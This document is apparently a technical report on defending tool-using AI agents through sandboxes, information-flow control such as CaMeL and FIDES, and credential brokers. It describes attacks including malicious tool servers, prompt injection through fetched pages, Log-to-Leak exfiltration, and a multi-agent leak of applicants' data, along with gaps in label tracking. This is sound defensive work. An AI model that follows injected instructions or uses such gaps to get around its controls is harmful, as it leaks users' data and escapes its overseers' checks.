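Suppose both of the documentation agent's servers run in tight sandboxes. The filesystem server can read the project and write the README but has no network access. The fetch server can contact the documentation site and can't open any of the developer's files.

A malicious filesystem server can receive the finished text from the host and write something else, such as a README with instructions to install a hostile package. The kernel allows this because the README is the one file the server may write, and the server then reports success. The host could catch the change by reading the file itself and comparing it with the text in the call. This check takes little effort, but it only works for effects that the host can inspect.

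Misuse of credentials is harder to catch. The postmark-mcp server sent its blind copies through Postmark, using the key it needed for its job, so a sandbox that allowed only Postmark's address would have let them through. A proxy that decrypts outgoing traffic could compare the recipients with those in the approved call, but somebody would have to write that comparison for each service.

A server can also return false results. The fetch server might alter a page to recommend the wrong library, and the model would then copy the error into the README. No process would have broken a rule. The host could compare the page with a copy obtained another way, unless the server is the only route to the data.

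The text a tool server returns can contain instructions as well as errors, which Acharya and Gupta call return value poisoning. Separate sandboxes keep two servers' processes apart, but the host reconnects them by showing one server's replies to a model that can call the other. Private code can then pass through the model from a server without network access to one without file access, while both servers stay within their limits. Acharya and Gupta describe the Log-to-Leak attack, in which a malicious tool gets the agent to send private data through a logging tool.

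A leak like this helps an attacker only if the data ends up somewhere the attacker can read it. The documentation site suits the attacker fairly poorly, because data hidden in a web address would normally appear only in the site's own logs. A code-hosting site or a cloud drive is much better, because the attacker can have an account there. Before allowing a site, the developer should ask who could read data the agent sends there, as well as whether the site's owner is honest.

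### When the server is remote

If the developer replaces the local fetch server with a remote one, the laptop's kernel can't stop the remote server's operator from keeping every request, altering every result or passing the data to others. Tightening the policy later won't recover data already sent.

The developer can still limit what the host sends. A fetch server needs a page's address, for example, but not an extra argument describing the project. The developer can also limit the credentials that the server holds. The Permit.io article recommends giving an agent only the overlap of several limits, and the same rule suits a remote server:

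rights(credential) = user's permissions ∩ task's scope ∩ policy for that kind of tool ∩ time window

Suppose a remote server proposes README changes on a code-hosting site. Its token could cover one repository, permit proposals but not merges, and expire after an hour. A hostile server can still propose a harmful change within those limits, and somebody has to review it.

Remote servers are the clearest reason not to rely on OS-level enforcement alone, because they run on another machine, where even a perfect sandbox on the laptop can't confine them.

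### Labelling data by source and secrecy

Several of these harms depend on where data came from and where it goes, which a rule about a single call usually can't express. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached when software copies or combines it. According to *SPA* (2026), a confidentiality label tracks how sensitive the data is, so that secrets don't reach unauthorised people. An integrity label tracks how trustworthy the data is, so that untrusted data doesn't influence sensitive actions.

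Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how labels combine. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. For integrity the rule is reversed, because anyone who could write to either document could have influenced the summary:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

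writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

The host can then enforce two policies. It sends data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data:

readers(channel) ⊆ readers(data)

The host also takes a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to act and the action's arguments depend entirely on trusted data. It can relax this rule for some arguments. For example, it can require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message.

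Because tracking data through a language model is difficult, Costa and colleagues give the model's output the combined label of its whole input. Once an ordinary agent reads one web page, all its later decisions count as untrusted, and the host has to block every consequential call.

CaMeL and FIDES avoid much of this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. Both build on Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern from 2023, in which a privileged model chooses the tool calls and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

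### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with an agent that finds Bob's email address in a channel's messages and tells him the time of a meeting. CaMeL handles this task as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request but none of the channel's messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps to read the channel, extract Bob's address and send him the message.
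2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter passes the messages to the quarantined model, which returns an email address.
4. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in the channel can't add a step, because the privileged model finished the program before the interpreter read any messages. But it might make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the policy has to block that. A policy that forbids messages to any address taken from untrusted text would also block the legitimate task, because Bob's real address came from the same text.

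CaMeL's protection against such substitutions therefore depends on how good its policies are. *SPA* points out that somebody has to write a policy for each tool, and that the guarantees depend on each policy being correct and complete.

### FIDES and the documentation agent

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft developed FIDES, in which a planner model requests tool calls one at a time, as in an ordinary agent, instead of writing a whole program in advance. If a result would make the planner's conversation less trusted or more secret, FIDES stores it in memory and gives the planner only a variable name. The planner can pass that variable to another tool or query a quarantined model about its contents.

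For the documentation agent, assume that the source code is trusted and private and that web pages are untrusted and public. A run could go like this:

1. The planner calls the read tool. FIDES stores the code in a variable, #source.
2. To find out which library to look up, the planner asks the quarantined model to pick one name from a list of 64 public libraries. The answer reveals at most 6 bits about the code, since 2⁶ = 64. The policy permits such a small disclosure, so the planner may read the name.
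3. The planner fetches the page about that library, and FIDES stores it in #page.
4. The quarantined model writes the README from #source and #page. FIDES stores the text in #readme and labels it untrusted and private.
5. The planner calls the write tool with the README's path and #readme. The policy requires a trusted path and a trusted decision to write, but allows untrusted text as the content. The text is private, but only the developer can read the file, so the write goes ahead.

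If the page contains an instruction to upload the source code, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't call tools. If the developer later asks the agent to publish the README, FIDES blocks the call until somebody authorises it, because the README's text derives from private code.

The injected instruction could still corrupt the README's text. Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which an email makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. A policy could also require trusted content, but then the agent could not use the fetched page at all.

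Step 2 relies on a feature of FIDES that gives short, constrained answers a more lenient label than free text. Costa and colleagues left constrained answers out of their main tests because most of the tasks didn't need them. They also created variables to hide only untrusted data, not private data, so their results don't cover every part of this example.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. Adding the checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, so the checks alone are enough for security. FIDES also hides data in variables, which mainly helps the agent finish its work despite the checks.

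The table gives the share of legitimate tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With GPT-4o, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, averaged over the four groups, against 42% for the ordinary agent with the same checks. Costa and colleagues emphasise this 8-point gain, which rose to 16 points with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. But a user deciding whether to adopt FIDES would also compare it with the unprotected agent, which completed 84% with GPT-4o. Protection therefore prevented the agent from completing about two in five of the tasks it could otherwise do. Some of these failures were intended, for example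 when a banking task told the agent to follow the instructions in an untrusted file.

The perfect security score warrants some caution. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels could not miss any attack in the test. A company labelling its own data would not have the list of attacks in advance. Costa and colleagues also set aside three cases that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successful attacks, because they judged the attacker had not really succeeded.

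*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports an independent test of CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without its policies, CaMeL completed 66.7% of tasks with one model and 70.8% with another. With the policies on, it completed 37.5% with both. No attack succeeded in the completed runs with policies, but only 5 of 622 had succeeded without them. The separation between CaMeL's own two models had already stopped nearly every attack, and the policies stopped the rest but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half.

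Banking is probably close to a worst case. Costa and colleagues classify 44% of banking tasks, but only 5% of workspace tasks, as ones where the right next step depends on data the agent has to read. The completion rates are also imprecise because there are only 16 banking tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss of utility in CaMeL's AgentDojo evaluations as comparatively modest.

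### Later attempts to recover the lost tasks

Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent that lets the planning model approve particular uses of untrusted data. The model has to write these approvals into its program before it reads anything from outside. If the user asks to pay a friend whose bank details are on a website, the program can approve using the details for that payment. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, and across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

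Both successful attacks were again authorised misuse, this time within the limits of a data-flow policy. The user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Information-flow control could have blocked the payment only by stopping the agent from using the file, as the user had asked it to do. Garby and colleagues report that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was the same case.

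AgentDojo is becoming too easy to be a good test of defences. *APPA* (2026) omits it partly because frontier models now resist its attacks with no added protection. After a blocked call, APPA tries to recover so that the agent can finish the task in a permitted way. On a newer benchmark, AgentThreatBench, it allowed none of 720 attacks and completed 64% to 77% of tasks. Comparison agents with open policies completed 90% to 92.5% of tasks but let 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeed. Protection still noticeably reduced task completion on harder attacks, though the figures aren't directly comparable with the AgentDojo results.

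Nikolaou and colleagues try to avoid some blocked calls by checking CaMeL's program before it runs. In one of their examples, a policy requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from a company's network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached the disconnection step, possibly after a long analysis. Their extension checks every path through the program in advance and prompts the privileged model to repair the plan. The extension may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops to keep the number of cases finite.

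### What the labels depend on

Labels protect data only if the software tracks them correctly. Garby and colleagues found a case where CaMeL fails to track a secret. In simplified form, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, and CaMeL leaves the variable labelled public even though its value reveals something about the balance. A later step can then send an email that depends on the variable. Randori runs on an interpreter with a machine-checked proof that rules out this class of flaw, but the proof doesn't cover whether the data's initial labels were correct.

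Labels can also disappear when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL without additional policies. The first coordinated the task, the second read job applications from a database, and the third sent a summary. The first two agents treated an instruction planted in the database as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then included it in its request to the third agent, which trusted the entire request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Labels could be lost in the same way if a tool server contains its own agent.

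Multi-CaMeL, a proposed defense, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On a benchmark for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trusted, and CaMeL's privileged model also relies on them when it writes its program. Both systems are designed for an attacker who controls a web page or an email, not one who wrote the tool. They can contain injected instructions in the fetch server's replies if the host labels those replies untrusted. But the planner reads the server's description directly, so a poisoned description can change the plan itself. A host that uses either system still has to review and pin tool descriptions.

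The host must also know what each tool reads and changes. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, every tool f has a set R(f) of data it may read and a set W(f) of data it may write. FIDES uses R(f) to label the tool's results and the data in W(f). The labels are reliable only if the following conditions hold:

what f actually reads ⊆ R(f)

what f actually writes ⊆ W(f)

Suppose the host records that the fetch tool reads public web pages and writes nothing. An unconfined malicious server can read the SSH key and send it directly to the attacker. FIDES cannot check this transfer because the key never passes through it. The server could also return the key inside a web page. FIDES would label that text public, and its confidentiality policy would let the agent send it anywhere.

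If the fetch server runs locally, a sandbox can enforce these conditions, at least for files and network addresses, by blocking its access to the developer's files and limiting its connections to the documentation site. If it runs remotely, the developer has to rely on the operator's account of what the tool reads and writes.

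## How can the two kinds of enforcement be combined, and at what cost?

A rule belongs in the layer that can both recognise a violation and stop it. Rules about files, processes and network destinations therefore belong in the operating system, and rules about recipients, amounts and purposes belong in middleware. Neither layer is well suited to controlling the use of passwords and keys, so a separate program called a credential broker can handle that.

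### Dividing the rules

Some rules are worth enforcing in both the kernel and the host. The kernel can limit the documentation agent's filesystem server to writing the README, and the host can refuse write calls with any other path. Only the kernel's limit holds against a hostile server, but the host can explain its refusal to the model. According to *Secure agent setup*, a guide from the open-source project Apache Magpie, a command that tries to access a blocked path just gets an error such as "No such file or directory". A model might conclude that the file is missing and try to recreate it. Magpie uses the operating system to confine commands and has the host ask for confirmation before actions that other people will see, such as publishing code.

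Many of the rules developers write don't fit an ordinary sandbox. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. About 17% concerned only the model's reasoning or writing, and 38% depended on what files contain. Another 29% concerned a single command, file access or connection, and 16% depended on several events, such as "run the full test suite before committing". Most of these rules describe good coding practice, so the percentages don't show how security rules would divide.

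An ordinary sandbox can't enforce the rule that tests must pass before a commit, because its decision about an action doesn't depend on earlier ones. The host can also miss a violation, for example when a script makes the commit. In ActPlane, the agent translates the rule into a formal one that names the project's test command. The Linux kernel then blocks commits by any process the agent has started until the tests have passed, and the agent receives an explanation. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives, which included checks on tool calls alone.

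ActPlane lets an agent write its own restrictions, but it loads the developer's rules before the agent starts, and the agent can only add to them. A hijacked agent could write useless rules for itself, but it could not loosen the developer's.

Dividing rules between layers can also leave gaps if the people who configure each layer assume the other covers a case. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) accepts a reference monitor made of several parts, such as an egress proxy and a tool gateway, but only if together they check every security-relevant action and nothing can bypass them. For the documentation agent, the developer would have to list every route to a file, including the host's built-in tools, the shell and each server, and find the check that covers each one.

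### Keeping secrets in a broker

NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that process sandboxes in containers don't hide environment variables, which often hold a tool server's keys. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that an agent with a key can both use it and reveal it. A tool server with a key can also do both.

A credential broker is a trusted program outside the sandbox that keeps the real key, so a tool server can use the key without holding it. The broker can make authenticated requests on the server's behalf or issue a temporary credential with narrow rights.

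Suppose the developer wants the documentation agent to upload its README to a branch, a separate line of changes, in a GitHub repository. Anthropic describes how the cloud version of Claude Code handles such a request:

1. Git, the version-control program, runs inside the sandbox and sends the request to a proxy outside it, with a limited credential made for this purpose.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the request, for example to make sure that the upload goes only to the permitted branch.
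3. The proxy attaches the real access token and forwards the request to GitHub.

The proxy checks the request that leaves the sandbox, which may differ from the tool call the host approved. It is therefore a good place to enforce rules about recipients against a dishonest server such as postmark-mcp.

Early tests suggest that brokers can keep keys out of an agent's reach. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports that a program logged in to GitHub through a vault without holding a credential. The researchers searched its environment variables and 12 places where credentials are often stored, and found none. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker of about 160 lines of Python, small enough to meet Anderson's requirement that people can analyse the whole mechanism. Its tokens expire quickly, and an agent that passes a token to another agent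 can narrow the token's rights but not widen them. In the researchers' own test, the broker blocked all four kinds of attack, including token theft, while the default set-up blocked none.

A broker makes a key harder to steal but doesn't ensure that a server uses it properly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that even a credential tied to one program can't prove that the model chose a tool for an authorised purpose. Similarly, in the healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), an attacker who takes over the agent can't get the raw keys but can still send requests through the proxy, which limits their number, size and destination.

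The broker also has to identify which program sent each request. GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the documentation for a system that runs agents on GitHub's automation service, warns that the system's model-access proxy doesn't distinguish the agent from other code in the same container. A tool server in that container can therefore use the agent's access to the model. Giving each server its own boundary and its own connection to the broker would solve this.

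Setting up a broker takes some work because most traffic is encrypted. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes two approaches. A decrypting proxy, like those used for egress control, can also add the key to each request. Or the developer can write a tool that passes each request to a service outside the sandbox, which adds the key. This avoids decryption but requires a tool for each service the agent uses. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), agent software still lacks standard practices for handling secrets.

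### One boundary or several

The developer can put one boundary around the host and all its local servers, or give each server its own. Let access(x) be everything that program x needs for its job. With a shared boundary, every server gets the combined access of all the programs inside:

rights(any server) = access(host) ∪ access(server 1) ∪ … ∪ access(server n)

With separate boundaries, each server gets only its own:

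rights(server i) = access(server i)

A shared boundary protects the rest of the laptop with a single policy, a large improvement for little work. However, each new server widens the permissions of all the others. If the developer adds a server that queries a customer database, the fetch server can connect to the database too, and may be able to read the database password. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes this problem on GitHub's automation service, where all the programs in a job share one set of permissions by default, so a rogue agent can interfere with tool servers and read their credentials.

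The table shows what the documentation agent's two servers could do under each arrangement. This assumes the shared boundary hides personal files such as the SSH key. It also assumes every process inside the boundary can write to the project and the host's settings, because Anthropic tells users of its sandbox runtime to allow both.

| | No boundary | One shared boundary | Separate boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
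| Filesystem server's files | Everything the developer can read or change | Can read and change the project and the host's settings | Can read the project and write the README |
| Filesystem server's network | Any address | The documentation site and the model provider | None |
| Fetch server's files | Everything the developer can read or change | Can read and change the project and the host's settings | Its own program files and system libraries, read-only |
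| Fetch server's network | Any address | The documentation site and the model provider | The documentation site |
| What a malicious fetch server could reach | The SSH key and all other personal files, which it could send anywhere | The project's code, any passwords stored in it and possibly the agent's login details, which it could send only to permitted addresses | The requests it receives and the documentation site |

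With the shared boundary, the fetch server can't take the SSH key, but it can alter the project's code, which the developer might later run outside the sandbox. With separate boundaries, it can do neither. In all three arrangements, it can return a false page or injected instructions, so the developer still needs middleware to check the calls that follow.

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents, the agent runs in one container and a trusted gateway starts local tool servers in separate containers. Each custom server has its own list of permitted websites. A second list, applied in middleware, specifies which of a server's tools the agent may call. The gateway holds the servers' credentials and passes each server only its own in environment variables, so a malicious server could copy its own key but not another server's.

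The agent also can't change anything on GitHub directly. It submits proposed changes to a buffer, and after it finishes, ordinary code checks their type, number and content. For example, the workflow's author can limit each run to three proposed code changes and have web addresses removed from the text. A second AI agent also looks for leaked secrets and malicious code before a separate job with write permission makes the changes. This arrangement suits overnight maintenance better than interactive work, because no change takes effect until the agent stops.

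If each server has its own boundary, someone must write a policy for each one, and a trusted program must start them. GitHub's gateway starts containers through Docker's control socket, which effectively gives it control of the whole machine, so an attacker who took over the gateway could undo the separation. A developer with many servers could put those with similar access and the same author inside one boundary, and keep separate boundaries for code from unknown authors and for servers that hold valuable credentials.

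### NVIDIA's list of controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, published three mandatory and six recommended controls for coding agents.

| Control | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow network connections only to known-good destinations | Mandatory | Stops data theft and remote control of the machine |
| Block writes outside the project folder | Mandatory | Programs outside the sandbox run or obey some of those files |
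| Block writes to agent configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | These files can start programs outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the project folder | Recommended | Hides secrets and information that would help an attacker |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts, including tool servers | Recommended | Many products confine only shell commands |
| Use a virtual machine | Recommended | A flaw in the sandbox's kernel then doesn't expose the real machine's kernel |
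| Ask every time an action would break the isolation | Recommended | An attacker could later exploit a saved approval |
| Supply secrets through a broker or similar mechanism | Recommended | A hijacked agent can then use only the current task's credentials |
| Delete or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Old sandboxes accumulate secrets and private code |

NVIDIA wrote the list mainly to address prompt injection, where the attacker works through the model. Against a hostile local tool server, sandboxing everything the editor starts should also be mandatory.

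NVIDIA suggests arranging permissions in tiers. A company bans access to its most sensitive files, and no user can override the ban. The agent can read and write freely in the project, except for configuration files. Named exceptions allow specific actions, such as reading the one SSH key that a code-hosting site requires. The user decides everything else case by case.

### Protecting the files that start tool servers

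A local tool server's configuration file contains the command that starts the server, so a sandboxed agent that can edit the file can choose a program that the host will later run outside the sandbox. If the developer then shares the project, the altered file can affect everyone who copies the project.

NVIDIA therefore says that the host should not even ask the user to approve such a change, and that users should edit these files by hand. Under its rules, an agent may change most other files outside the project if the user approves. The stricter rule seems justified, because the user would be approving a small change to a settings file, and the prompt might not show the program that would later do the harm. The drawback is that the agent can't install a tool server for the user.

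The sandbox's own program and settings need the same protection. Anthropic tells users to install its sandbox runtime outside every folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise, code inside the sandbox could replace the program that is supposed to confine it the next time it runs.

Blocking writes doesn't help if a project contained a malicious configuration when the developer downloaded it. NVIDIA lists this among the risks that remain after the mandatory controls. Sandboxing the servers themselves limits the damage.

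### Broken tools and set-up work

Speed is a minor problem, since Bühler and colleagues measured a delay of only a few hundred milliseconds when a server starts. Broken tools are a bigger one. According to Anthropic, Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither does watchman, which some test tools use to detect changed files. On recent versions of Ubuntu, a common form of Linux, the user must also change a system security policy before the sandbox will start.

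GitHub found that many coding agents are built to run with full access to the machine and "break if containerized naively". So it offers a more permissive mode that lets the agent use the machine's installed programs and write to the user's home directory. This is less dangerous on GitHub's automation machines than on a laptop, where the home directory holds personal files.

Set-up effort depends on the boundary. Anthropic rates it as minimal to low for Claude Code's built-in sandbox, low for the runtime that also covers tool servers, medium or higher for containers, and high for a virtual machine that the user manages. Scott Logic warns that moving an existing development environment into containers can be straightforward, a lot of work or impractical, depending on the software. It also found that process sandboxes for agents were much less mature on Windows than on macOS or Linux.

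### Policies that grow and sandboxes that people turn off

When a restriction blocks legitimate work, the quickest fix is usually to widen the policy. Each exception may be reasonable, but people seldom remove one after the task is over. Scott Logic points out that useful agents also need access to outside services, such as source control and issue trackers, so a confined agent can end up with most of the developer's privileges.

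UpGuard (2026), a security company, analysed more than 18,000 agent configuration files from public GitHub repositories and reports that one in five developers let the agent perform high-risk actions without oversight. SecurityBrief UK reports that one in five allowed unrestricted file deletion. Part of the cause is that the agent software proposes broad permission rules. According to UpGuard, after a user approves a command for one purpose, Claude Code may offer to allow it with any arguments.

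The sample probably isn't representative, because developers don't normally publish their local settings, and those who do may be less careful than others. The files also don't show whether the agent ran in a container, where deleting files would do less harm. But the same pressure applies to lists of permitted folders and websites, so a sandbox's policy could widen in the same way.

Some people avoid the restrictions altogether. Anthropic's list of security risks includes users who ask an agent to bypass a check they find annoying. A company can prevent some of this with settings that users can't change. OpenAI (2026) requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox, but lets certain common, harmless commands run outside it without approval. It also uses logs to see how often the network limits block or interrupt work, and adjusts the limits. This is a sensible way to keep a policy usable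 if someone checks that each blocked connection was legitimate before allowing it.

Central settings don't always stop users from loosening restrictions. The University of Vermont tells its administrators that users can't override a centrally managed deny rule in Claude Code's permissions. But users can widen what sandboxed commands may read, because Claude Code merges the lists from different settings files. Administrators can turn on an option that ignores users' additions to the list of readable folders.

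### Fewer interruptions

A sandbox also saves users time. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but doesn't explain how it measured this. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies counted different things in different products, so the figures don't show that one sandbox is better.

Both figures measure convenience, not security, because a sandbox that allowed every action could eliminate all the prompts without protecting anything. Anthropic's figure also comes from a sandbox around shell commands, so it isn't evidence about the effect of confining tool servers.

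Convenience can still improve security indirectly. People are more likely to keep using a sandbox that saves them work, and they may read the remaining prompts more carefully if there are fewer of them. The second effect is plausible because testers' attention declined over a session, but neither company reports having tested it.

### When middleware alone is reasonable

Anthropic acknowledges that "not every deployment needs maximum security". Middleware alone can be reasonable if the organisation wrote the tool servers itself, none of the tools runs arbitrary code, and the servers' processes can access little of value. For example, an agent might book meeting rooms through an in-house server, on a machine with no other data and with a credential that works only for bookings. The likely harms are wrong bookings, which a permission rule can limit better than a sandbox can.

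The organisation should still pin the servers' dependencies and review updates, because trusted developers can still use unsafe packages. For outside servers, Anthropic recommends using providers the user trusts. It reviews entries in its directory against listing criteria but doesn't audit any tool server's security, so a listing isn't enough reason to run a server without a sandbox.

The value of the data depends on what the server's process can reach, which may be much more than the task requires. Writing a README is a low-stakes task, but the documentation agent's servers run on a laptop with an SSH key, so middleware alone is a poor choice if a stranger wrote either server. If the developer used only remote servers and gave the agent no shell tool, the laptop would have no server processes to confine. Protection would then depend mostly on the host's checks and narrowly scoped credentials.
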